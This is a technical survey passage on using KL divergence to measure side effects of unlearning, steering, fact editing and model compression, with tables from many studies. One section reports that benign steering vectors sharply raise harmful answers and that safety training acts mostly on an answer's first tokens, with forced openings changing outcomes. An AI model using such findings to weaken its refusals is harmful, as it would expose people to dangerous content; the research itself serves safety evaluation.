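After training, researchers can measure KL from the original model as they would for an activation edit. If they measure it on the retain set used for the penalty, a low value mainly shows that training lowered it there, as with Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model. A model has billions of weights and a retain set may contain only a few hundred answers, so very different models can agree on those answers and disagree elsewhere.

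Singh and colleagues measured the accuracy of several methods on the 400 retain questions used in training and on the 100 held-out ones. The gap between the two can be large.

| Method | Retain term | Training questions (originally 52.6%) | Held-out questions (originally 60.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Ordinary training | 70.2% | 45.4% |
| Gradient difference | Ordinary training | 58.9% | 48.8% |
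| JensUn | JSD from the original | 49.2% | 50.4% |
| RMU | Distance between activations | 51.8% | 59.4% |

A model trained with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, gained 18 points on the questions used in training and lost 15 on held-out ones. The training questions alone would suggest that unlearning had made the model more knowledgeable. A divergence penalty narrows the gap but doesn't close it. JensUn, which uses one, lost 3 points on the training questions and 10 on the held-out ones. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which acts on activations, lost almost nothing on either set, but the model still answered 19% of the forget questions. The held-out questions were closely related to the training ones. For instance, where training covered Apollo 11, the held-out set covered Apollo 17.

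A model can also learn to tell the forget set from the retain set by format. Yao and colleagues warn that if the forget set consists of questions and the retain set consists of book pages, the model may learn to behave badly whenever it sees a question. KL on other book pages would stay low even though the model had become useless for answering questions. They recommend using the same format for both sets.

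KL therefore has to be measured on new text, but a low value still applies only to text of that kind. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which Llama-3-8B unlearned facts about famous people. Its score on closely related knowledge fell from 0.82 to 0.57, while its score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, rose from 0.63 to 0.64.

### Distance from a retrained model

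When the purpose of unlearning is to delete someone's data, the ideal result is the model the developer would have had without that data. That model may differ from the original, even on retained text. Suppose the forget set contains many articles about a chef, and a retained article includes the words "The restaurant was founded by". The original model gives the chef's name a probability of 0.9, while a model retrained without the deleted articles gives it 0.3. An unlearned model that matches the retrained one perfectly has a forward KL of 0.79 nats from the original at that position. A retain penalty pushes this KL toward zero, but at zero the deleted articles would still influence the prediction.

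In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) directly measured how far an unlearned model was from a retrained one. Their model was an image classifier small enough to retrain in five minutes. They trained it on 40,000 pictures, chose 5,000 to forget, and trained a second model on the other 35,000. Their unlearning methods reset 30% of the weights and retrain those weights on the retained pictures. The baseline resets the weights that matter most for the forgotten pictures. One alternative subtracts each weight's importance for the retained pictures from its importance for the forgotten ones before choosing which to reset, and another divides by it. They averaged KL(unlearned || retrained) over the forgotten pictures.

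| Model | Test accuracy | Accuracy on forgotten pictures | KL from retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.9% | 100% | – |
| Retrained | 85.9% | 86.3% | 0 |
| Baseline | 83.3% | 83.6% | 0.443 |
| Difference | 84.8% | 85.1% | 0.380 |
| Ratio | 87.3% | 90.1% | 0.482 |

The ratio method has the best test accuracy and stays closest to the original model, but it has the highest KL from the retrained model because it forgot too little. The retrained model still recognizes 86% of the pictures left out of its training, because they resemble others, so reducing that accuracy to zero would also have been a mistake. KL from the original model can't identify the right amount of forgetting, since it only shows that something changed.

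The retrained model is an imperfect reference too. Training involves chance, so two models retrained on the same data would differ, and a KL of 0.380 is hard to judge without knowing how much such models usually differ. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues also trained the original model for 50 passes over the data and the retrained model for 35, which may account for some of the difference between them.

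Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive. Maini and colleagues avoid the problem by teaching the model about invented authors in a short extra round of training, which they can repeat without the ones to be forgotten. Yao and colleagues instead use the original model as the reference, assuming that unlearning should not affect normal answers. That is reasonable because they want to stop harmful answers, not reproduce a model that never saw certain data. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of weapons probably doesn't want the other effects of deleting every related chemistry text from the training data.

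The choice between the original and retrained models matters more for retained text that is closely connected to the forget set. In Choi and colleagues' experiments with the invented authors, the original and retrained versions of Llama-3.2-1B had the same utility score, 0.61, when the forget set was a tenth of the data. But little can be inferred about one invented author from facts about another, so this is close to the case where the choice matters least.

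### KL compared with utility scores

Most unlearning benchmarks don't use KL to evaluate utility. Maini and colleagues score answers in three ways:

- Answer probability is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens.
- ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears, in the same order, in the answer that the model writes.
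- The truth ratio divides the average probability of several false answers by that of a paraphrased true one, again adjusting for length. On retained questions the score is one minus this ratio, or zero if the ratio exceeds one.

They apply these three scores to retained authors, real authors and general facts. Choi and colleagues use the same scores and add a measure of fluency. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) uses text overlap and an AI judge to evaluate answers to harmless questions about the same concepts as the harmful ones, such as cybersecurity.

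KL and these scores can disagree. Suppose the retain set has 150 answers of six tokens each, one of which is "The capital of France is Paris". After unlearning, the model's predictions are unchanged except at the last token of that answer, where the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of "Marseille" rises from 0.05 to 0.85. Forward KL is 1.84 nats at that token but only 0.002 nats when averaged over all 900 tokens. That average is below any cut-off in use, even though the model would now usually answer "Marseille".

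Now suppose that the unlearned model retains all the original's knowledge but usually begins its replies with the answer, as in "Paris is the capital of France". At the first token of every reply, the probability of "The" falls from 0.95 to 0.04, and the probability of the answer rises from 0.04 to 0.95. Forward KL is 2.88 nats at each first token. If the model's predictions for the other tokens in the original wording are unchanged, the mean is 0.48 nats per token.

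| | One fact lost | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per-token KL | 0.002 nats | 0.48 nats |
| Correct answers | 149 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| ROUGE-L of the answer about France | 0.83 | 0.50 |

KL is more than 200 times as high for the model that made no mistakes. Text overlap also ranks the models wrongly. The ROUGE-L values come from Singh and colleagues, who use these two sentences to show that the score can be higher for a false answer than for a true one. Answer probability is better at detecting the lost fact, falling from 0.98 to 0.68 if the first five tokens are certain. But it would also fall for the reworded answers, because it depends on the exact wording of the reference. The truth ratio uses a paraphrase, so it depends less on the original wording. For short factual answers, the most direct test is a judge that checks correctness. Singh and colleagues had six people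 review their AI judge's verdicts on 360 answers, and all six gave the same assessment in 96.7% of cases.

The text-overlap scores in Kale and Harris also depend on wording. Qwen-2.5-32B scored 0.39 on harmless questions before any training on their data and 0.68 after training on the reference answers. Much of that gain could come from learning the style of the references, so a later drop might mean that the model had lost only that style.

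Utility scores can also distinguish damage from improvement, which KL can't. In Singh and colleagues' test, the original Llama got about 40% of the held-out retain questions wrong, and a model with zero KL from it would make the same errors.

KL also detects changes that don't affect a particular score. Multiple-choice scores are especially insensitive to such changes because the tests compare only a few options. In the main experiment, SimNPO reduced Llama's MMLU score only from 59.6% to 57.7%, but the unlearned model's win rate on general prompts was 0.10, and its replies were far more repetitive than the original model's. Choi and colleagues point out a similar weakness in fluency measures. At very high learning rates, models repeated "I don't know", which is fluent English, and their utility scores recovered slightly. Forward KL on retained questions would be high for such a model because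 the model would give almost no probability to the original's answers.

A quality score can also stay nearly the same while the answers change. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, with the random-answer term included, a reward model's average rating of Llama 2's replies to normal questions barely changed (from −3.34 to −3.44). But the unlearned model's replies were less similar to the original model's (−1.32) than two sets of the original's replies were to each other (−0.42), on a scale where higher means closer. The similarity score doesn't measure whether this difference matters to users.

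## Which texts count as unrelated

Unlearning can leave distant knowledge almost intact while destroying facts close to the forget set, so the result of a check for side effects depends heavily on the texts used. Activation edits have the same problem. Researchers have measured the side effects of these edits on web pages, Wikipedia sentences, harmless requests and an essay about shipping, treating all of these as unrelated to the edit.

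### What the usual corpora leave out

| Reference text | Used by | Covers | Mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (OpenWebText) | Li and colleagues | Many subjects and styles of English prose | Chat format, other languages |
| Wikipedia sentences (WikiText-2) | Sadeghi and Becker | Encyclopedic English | Chat format, informal language, code, long texts |
| Harmless instructions (Alpaca) | Arditi and colleagues | Short requests in chat format | Harmful or borderline requests, long conversations |
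| Essay on another topic | Turner and colleagues | One subject in one style | Nearly everything else |
| Retain set of questions | Maini and colleagues | Knowledge similar to the forget set | Open conversation, code, long texts |

These texts are all mainly in English and contain little step-by-step reasoning. An edit that made a model answer German questions in English could produce almost no KL divergence on any of them. Short texts also can't show whether an edited model still uses a detail from 50,000 tokens earlier.

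Whether harmful requests count as unrelated text depends on the edit. They are the target of an edit that removes refusals, but they are unrelated to an edit meant to improve truthfulness. In the second case, a developer would want to know whether the model still refuses them, which can't be tested with harmless instructions.

Retain sets are the texts closest to what the edit targets, but they take work to build. *CURaTE* (2026), a paper on unlearning without a retain set, lists retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples on four benchmarks and argues that collecting them slows unlearning down. *Opt-Out* (2024) used a much larger set for unlearning 20 real-world entities, with 90,954 examples drawn from Wikipedia about 144 neighbouring entities.

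### How researchers decide that a text is unrelated

The simplest method is a keyword filter. Turner and colleagues, for example, used nine wedding-related words to sort web documents. Such a filter misses a page about "tying the knot" and can wrongly exclude a page that shares only a word with the target. It is also hard to make complete. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* describes someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song but doesn't know which documents, quotations or near-duplicates in the training data the model learned the lyrics from.

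Choosing a different topic avoids some of these errors, but texts on different topics can still share a format or a type of question. Relying on dataset labels can also cause errors. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier forget set about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. One of its 20 questions was about which NASA center was responsible for the shuttle program, a fact they thought a model should keep.

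The right label also depends on how much the model is supposed to forget. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes erasing specific knowledge about a person or institution from erasing all knowledge about them. For example, the year of Challenger's first flight belongs in the retain set if the model should forget only the disaster, but in the forget set if it should forget everything about the shuttle.

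Researchers often assume without checking that a corpus is unrelated to an edit's target. Web text covers almost every topic, including the target. Suppose that 1% of a corpus is about weddings, and that adding a wedding vector produces a mean KL of 1 nat on that text and 0.001 nats elsewhere. The overall mean is 0.011 nats, and 91% of it comes from the wedding text, where the effect is intended. Another edit could have the same overall mean with all of its KL on pages about medicine.

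A very distant corpus creates the opposite problem, because almost any edit looks specific when measured on it. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) removed an invented author from a model and used general trivia questions as the retain set. A model could still answer all of those questions after forgetting every other invented author.

### Retained knowledge at graded distances

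Peleg and colleagues built an evaluation called SUITE to measure how far forgetting spreads. Its four forget topics are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, they wrote questions about 25 facts to forget and a much larger set of questions about facts to keep.

The researchers sorted most of the retained questions into 16 tiers, from closest to the topic to most distant. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 contains questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Nearby tiers cover subjects like the Columbia disaster, and the most distant ones cover other accidents and space missions. The researchers used a language model to draft the tiers, then corrected them by hand.

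Other questions resemble the forget set only in wording. Some copy its syntax, so a question about how many seconds Challenger flew becomes one about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Others use its words in a different sense, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, the lowest point of the ocean floor. The last group of questions tests general knowledge.

To see what a simpler evaluation misses, Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget the disaster using only retain questions from tiers 1 to 5. This copied the design of Singh and colleagues' earlier dataset, which scores a model on rephrased versions of its own training questions. Peleg and colleagues then tested these models on SUITE's new questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. PDU treats unlearning as optimization under constraints, and JensUn++ is a new version of JensUn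 that trains models to refuse politely.

| Questions | Original | Gradient difference | NPO | PDU | RMU | JensUn | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training retain set, rephrased | 27.7 | 44.9 | 76.5 | 46.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 24.1 |
| Tier 0, the shuttle itself | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiers 1–5, new questions | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 24.0 | 37.6 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Tiers 6–15 | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 44.8 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
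| Same syntax | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Same words | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 70.0 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 58.0 | 56.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 58.3 | 58.5 |

NPO raised the model's accuracy on the training retain set from 27.7% to 76.5%, but accuracy on new questions from the same tiers fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. No method lost more than 1.3 points on the multiple-choice test MMLU, although gradient difference lost 22 points on open questions about general knowledge.

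JensUn++ stayed within 5 points of the original model everywhere except tier 0, where it fell from 44% to zero. Each tier has only 25 test questions, but a drop from 11 correct answers to none is too large to attribute to chance. The damage was confined to facts about the shuttle, so tests on more distant text could not have found it.

This happened largely because the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget questions, so a model could reduce its loss by treating the word itself as the thing to forget. The RMU model came close to this, producing gibberish for all ten benign questions containing "Challenger", including one about a Dodge muscle car. When the researchers changed the word to lower case, the model gave plausible but often wrong answers.

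Training on SUITE's full set of retained questions helped. After removing all four topics in turn, JensUn++ scored 38.7% on tier 0, compared with 44.0% for the original model. The other four methods tested this way scored between 17.3% and 30.7%, though all stayed within 4 points of the original on general knowledge.

Peleg and colleagues measured accuracy, as judged by a language model, not KL. One would still expect a high KL on Tier 0, since models that had previously answered correctly now refused or wrote nonsense. Measuring KL separately on each tier would show how quickly an edit's effect fades with distance, which a single average can't show.

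### Questions with the same form

Text can be unrelated to the target in topic but similar in form. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, made Llama-3-8B forget ten famous people and compared how much this damaged its answers to three groups of questions. The first group was about people with close links to the targets, such as Emma Watson when the target is J. K. Rowling. The second was about people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain. The third was about people outside both groups but copied the form of the forget questions, as in "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

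To measure similarity of form, they replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and computed

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one question into the other) / (length of the longer question)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a character. They counted two questions as similar in form at 0.75 or above and as different at 0.4 or below. Their utility score averages four measures of answer quality. All four unlearning methods reduced it most on questions of the same form.

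| Unlearning method | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −42% | −43% | −51% |
| NPO | −43% | −43% | −52% |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | −72% | −74% | −77% |
| Preference for "I don't know" over the answer | −76% | −70% | −82% |

Paraphrasing the questions shrank the gap to between 2 and 9 points but didn't eliminate it, so wording can't be the whole explanation. Questions of the same form often ask for the same type of fact, such as a date of birth, so the model may be losing its ability to retrieve that type of fact. In a related result, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that further training on data with similar syntax brought back forgotten content even when the topics didn't overlap.

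Chang and Lee also report that, for the invented authors in TOFU, utility falls more on questions of the same form than on questions about the same topic, but their scores contradict this. With gradient ascent, utility fell by 35% on questions of the same form and by 42% on other questions about authors. It also fell more on the second group with both "I don't know" methods, and about equally on the two groups with NPO. The evidence that form matters more than topic therefore comes from one model and ten people.

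They also tested which questions work best in a KL penalty during training. With gradient ascent, penalizing KL on questions of the same form gave the best utility on all three groups.

| Questions in the KL penalty | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked people | 0.315 | 0.313 | 0.280 |
| Same profession | 0.408 | 0.287 | 0.384 |
| Same form | 0.481 | 0.484 | 0.463 |
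| Original model | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.770 |

With NPO, questions of the same form were again the best choice for all three groups, but by smaller margins. For the two methods that teach the model to say "I don't know", the choice made little difference, and every score was below 0.24. Some of the variation is hard to explain. For example, gradient ascent scored better on people in the same profession without any penalty (0.415) than with a penalty on that group (0.287). This may be partly because the researchers adjusted the training to reach a similar amount of forgetting each time.

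*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) compared a retain set of neighbouring facts with one of general Wikipedia text. Under a KL penalty, using Wikipedia instead of neighbouring facts lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 0.616 to 0.603. The drop is small, but it is further evidence that a penalty protects the kind of text it is computed on better than other text.

### KL on prompts close to an edited fact

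Researchers who edit single facts have made the most direct case for measuring KL close to the target. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) studies methods that change a model's weights so that it makes a false claim, for example that the Louvre is in Rome. The standard benchmark, CounterFact, tests for side effects with prompts about similar subjects whose facts should stay the same. For each prompt, it checks only whether the true answer is still more probable than the false one from the edit.

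Comparing only the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" misses changes to other words. An edited model may, for example, give "Vatican" a higher probability after any mention of the Louvre. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore computed forward KL over the whole vocabulary on the same neighbouring prompts, and called it neighbourhood KL divergence. They also made each prompt harder by putting the edited fact in front of it. For instance, a prompt about Montesquieu's native language begins with the false statement that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English.

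The tests on GPT-2-XL covered three editing methods. ROME changes one layer, MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and the third is fine-tuning with a limit on how much the weights can change.

| Method | True answer preferred, plain prompt | True answer preferred, edit mentioned | KL, plain prompt | KL, edit mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78% | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 71% | 38% | 0.0000072 | 0.0000095 |
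| ROME | 76% | 14% | 0.0000015 | 0.000033 |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 0.0000003 | 0.0000090 |

Mentioning the edit in the prompt raised KL about 20-fold for ROME and 30-fold for MEMIT, but by only a third for fine-tuning. ROME looked far more specific than fine-tuning on plain prompts but far less specific on these harder ones. In the larger model GPT-J, fine-tuning went from the second-lowest KL of the three methods to the lowest. KL also has an advantage over the older score here, because it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, including the extra sentence. That sentence disrupts even the unedited model, which rated the true answer more likely only 52% of the time.

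The KL values are too small to be in nats. ROME lowered the average probability of the true answer minus that of the false one from 0.08 to −0.38 on the harder prompts. By Pinsker's inequality, a change that large requires a mean KL of at least 0.1 nats, about 3,000 times the reported 0.000033. The numbers would make sense if the code had used the default setting of PyTorch's KL function, which averages over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing over them. Multiplying ROME's value by the vocabulary size gives about 1.7 nats. The ranking of methods would be the same either way, but these figures can't be meaningfully compared with a cut-off like 0.1.

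The older comparison of two answers is still used. *AlphaEdit* (2024), an editing method, defines specificity as the share of neighbouring prompts on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the edited one.

### What a shift on unrelated text can reveal

Distant text is still useful, because some edits leave traces even on text unrelated to them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly finetuned models. They had trained 20 of them on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as bad advice about baking cakes. The other 13 came from earlier studies and had learned, for example, to give risky financial advice, hide a secret word in a guessing game or express a love of cats.

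The researchers ran each trained model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and averaged the difference across the samples at each of the first five token positions. Differences that vary from text to text mostly cancel in the average, leaving a constant shift.

They then translated the shift into words by inserting it into a prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted. Depending on the type of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training material. Adding the shift to the activations during ordinary conversation also produced text related to that material. For example, when they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a cozy cat coffee.

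To check that they weren't reading meaning into noise, they gave these results to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. When the agent could ask each model five test questions, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the activation differences did so for 39%.

This study measured activations, and a shift in activations need not change a model's predictions. In two of the three models examined, however, the shift slightly worsened predictions on web text, since removing it improved them. The effect also seems specific to narrow training. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and mixing an equal amount of web text into the training material was enough to make the agent fail, although in one model the extra text also weakened what the model learned.

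The same reasoning applies to predictions. Suppose an edit raises the total probability of cat-related words from 0.01% to 0.1% everywhere and scales all other words down by the same factor. The forward KL is 0.0007 nats, which is below the budgets at which Sadeghi and Becker compared steering vectors. Another edit could reach the same KL by slightly changing the balance between "large" and "big", and the two edits would seem equally harmless to anyone who looked only at the KL.

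One can tell them apart by adding up each token's signed change in probability over the whole corpus. Over 100,000 positions, the first edit raises the expected number of cat-related words from 10 to 100, so these words would stand out in the list of totals. The check takes almost no extra compute, since measuring KL already requires both distributions.

### How many texts are enough

Even a well-chosen corpus is only a sample. Suppose that a researcher calls a text changed if its mean KL exceeds 0.1 nats, draws 200 texts at random and finds none that changed. If a share p of all such texts would show a change, the chance of missing every one is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

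p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

so with 95% confidence, up to about 1.5% of texts could still show the change. Dividing 3 by the number of texts gives nearly the same answer.

| Texts with no change | Share that could still change (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The bound holds only for texts like those in the sample, and it requires the texts to be independent. If the edit's effect depends on an article's subject, 200 sentences from ten articles are closer to ten independent observations than to 200.

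### Why tokens are not independent samples

The average KL over 200 documents of 1,000 tokens each is less precise than an average of 200,000 independent values, because tokens in the same document share a subject, a style and a language. An edit that disturbs predictions about medicine will affect many tokens in a medical article and few in a football report.

For documents of equal length m, the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

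1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the KL values of two tokens in the same document. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is about 51, so the 200,000 tokens are worth only about 3,900 independent ones.

Bootstrapping by document takes this into account without any need to estimate ρ:

1. For each document, record the sum of its KL values and the number of scored tokens.
2. Draw as many documents as the corpus contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
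3. Divide the total KL of the drawn documents by their total number of tokens.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose 195 of the 200 documents have a KL of 0.002 nats at every token and the other five have 0.4. The mean is 0.012. Resampling tokens as if they were independent gives an interval from 0.0117 to 0.0122. Resampling documents gives 0.004 to 0.022, because the number of high-KL documents in a draw ranges from about one to ten.

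When comparing two edits, a researcher should use the same resampled documents for both and compute the difference in KL divergence for each resample, since a document with high divergence under one edit often has high divergence under the other. The unit to resample also depends on the experiment's design. In Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues' experiments, each edit comes with several neighbouring prompts that all test the same changed weights, so the natural unit is the edit together with all its prompts.

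The bootstrap can't account for kinds of text that the sample missed. If all 200 documents had a KL of 0.002, every draw would give exactly 0.002 and the interval would have no width. By the earlier bound, up to 1.5% of documents could still have a KL of 0.4, which would make the true mean 0.008, four times the estimate.

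## What the per-token average hides

Suppose an edited model has a KL of 0.001 nats at 9,990 token positions and 8 nats at ten others. The mean is 0.009 nats, less than a tenth of the 0.1 cut-off, but the ten positions account for 89% of the total. At any of them, a token that the unedited model was certain to produce could now have a probability of 0.03%. Adding 90,000 more positions at 0.001 nats lowers the mean to 0.0018, even though the edit is just as disruptive at those ten positions.

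### Why a few tokens carry most of the KL

Context nearly determines most tokens. After "the United States of", a model is almost certain to predict "America", and a small edit hardly changes that. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures the uncertainty in a next-token distribution. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) sorts the tokens in models' written-out reasoning by entropy and finds that the 60% with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy.

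KL tends to be high where entropy is high. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared a reasoning model with a compressed copy on maths problems. KL at each position had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original model's entropy there. This fits the square rule for small edits, under which KL is close to zero wherever the model is nearly certain.

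*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the uncertain positions forks, because the token chosen there can change the direction of the reasoning. But many uncertain positions matter little. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of uncertainty between "company" and "company's", and *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens served to plan the solution. A KL of several nats at one token may therefore mean a reversed decision or a swapped phrase, and someone usually has to read the text to tell which.

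Felicio measures how concentrated KL is by dividing the average of √KL by the square root of the average KL. The ratio is 1 if every token has the same KL, and it falls as a few tokens account for more of the total. It is 0.36 in the example with ten bad tokens. For compressed models, Felicio found a typical ratio of 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.75 on Wikipedia text, so KL in the example is about as concentrated as it is on real maths answers. KL from activation edits may be distributed differently, but the heavy tails in Turner and colleagues' wedding data suggest that it can be concentrated too.

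Concentration also explains much of why KL values from different corpora are hard to compare. When a few tokens account for most of the KL, the edit changes the model's predictions a great deal at those tokens and very little at the others. At the same mean KL, Felicio's compressed models changed their most probable token less often on maths than on Wikipedia text.

### The first tokens of an answer

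*Steering Externalities* describes a case where the concentrated changes mattered for safety. The researchers built two steering vectors for harmless purposes. One made chat models less likely to refuse ordinary requests, and the other made them answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked, but they also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

With the first vector, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 38.5% of 400 harmful requests harmfully, up from 2%, without any attempt to trick the model. The JSON vector has no obvious connection to safety, yet it raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers from zero to 11.5%. Refusals were also measured on a second set of harmful requests by two automatic judges.

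| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused, first judge | Harmful requests refused, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 9% → 6% | 85% → 79% | 90% → 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2% → 0% | 25% → 11% | 86% → 30% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 18% → 1% | 85% → 53% | 90% → 68% |

Each cell gives the rate before and after steering with the first vector. The judges disagree widely about the original Llama-3 (25% against 86%), so the size of its drop is uncertain, but both found a drop in all three models.

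To see where steering changed the predictions, the researchers computed KL token by token for Llama-3 and Gemma. They used 125 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from another model, and a set of harmless requests with ordinary answers. With both vectors, KL was highest at the first few tokens of the answer, especially on harmful requests, then quickly settled at a lower level.

The first tokens of an answer often determine whether a model refuses, and an average over a long answer can hide a change in them. Suppose an edit cuts the chance that the first token begins a refusal from 90% to 10%. The forward KL at that token must be at least 1.76 nats, but this minimum adds only 0.0035 nats to the mean over a 500-token answer.

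The fixed answers probably exaggerate the contrast between early and late tokens. By the twentieth token, the context for both models already contains part of a harmful answer, and the unsteered model may be as likely as the steered one to continue it. The low KL there doesn't mean the two models would generate similar answers on their own. KL also can't show that the early probability moved away from refusals, so the evidence for that is the measured drop in refusals.

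The method comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared chat models with their versions from before safety training, using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later, which suggested that safety training had mostly taught the models how to begin a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

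The paper also tests how much the opening matters by fixing the first words of the answer. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". This is stronger evidence of the opening's influence than the KL curve, because it shows that changing the opening alone can change the rest of the answer.

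Newer safety training doesn't always follow this pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond, and KL peaks near the decision instead of at the start. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, KL on safety data stays high throughout the response while KL on general data stays low. An edit that weakened either model's safety might therefore have its effect long after the first few tokens.

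### Damage that appears later

A cut-off measured only at the first token, such as Arditi and colleagues', has the opposite weakness, because an edit could pass it and still cause problems hundreds of tokens into the answer.

Lotfi and colleagues studied a failure of this kind in compressed reasoning models. Reducing a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 3 bits per weight lowered its accuracy on 500 maths problems from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average reasoning from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. The researchers sorted the wrong answers by cause, with help from GPT-5. In 19 of the wrong answers before compression and 139 after, the model had reached the correct solution but then failed to commit to it. This failure develops over thousands of tokens, so KL at the first token would be a poor guide to it.

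Steering can cause a different problem over several turns of a conversation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told models to be dishonest or dismissive and used steering to counteract the instruction. One method added the same vector to every activation. Two others changed an activation only if it fell on the wrong side of a boundary between good and bad behaviour.

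In single replies from Llama-3.3-70B, all three methods made the model more honest, with coherence scores of about 87 to 89 out of 100. Over longer conversations, the constant vector made the model repeat itself heavily, both within and across replies. The selective methods caused much less repetition, but most of this difference would not have shown up in a test of single replies.

### What each answer counts for

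The average also depends on whether every token or every answer gets equal weight. Suppose an edit produces a mean KL of 0.5 nats per token on each of nine 20-token answers, and 0.01 nats per token on one 2,000-token answer. The average is about 0.05 nats if tokens are weighted equally and about 0.45 nats if answers are.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.05 nats |
| Average within each answer, then over answers | 0.45 nats |
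| Sum within each answer, then average over answers | 11 nats |

The first two results differ ninefold because the long answer contains 92% of the tokens but is only one of the ten answers. The total KL is 20 nats for the long answer and 10 for each short one, so the long answer has the highest total even though it has the lowest KL per token.

Published studies weight tokens differently. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, which studied compressed models on multiple-choice questions, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) averaged KL over the tokens of each answer option, then over the options, then over the questions, so a question with long options counts no more than one with short options. Nikolić and colleagues pooled all the response tokens in their response-only measure, which gives long responses more weight. Averaging by answer suits a developer who cares about the typical reply, since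 averaging by token describes the typical prediction instead.

A curve of KL by position has a similar problem. Only answers with at least 1,000 tokens contribute to the value at position 1,000. If the short answers are mostly refusals and the long ones mostly essays, the end of the curve covers a different mix of prompts than the start, and a fall in KL may reflect that change more than the distance from the start. Plotting a separate curve for each type of prompt, as the steering study did for harmful and harmless requests, reduces this problem.

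### Large shifts behind a small average

Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in log-probability for every token of a Wikipedia test set under four compression methods. The changes looked like symmetric noise around zero. Such noise cancels out in perplexity, however strong it is, but not in KL.

llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, the documentation for a measurement tool in a program that runs language models, gives detailed figures for compressed versions of Llama 3 8B on the same kind of text. "Probability" here means the probability of the token that actually came next.

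| Version | Mean KL | Same top token | Mean change in probability | Worst 1% of tokens lost at least | Best 1% gained at least | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.0014 | 97.7% | −0.02 points | 3.7 points | 3.5 points | 24 points |
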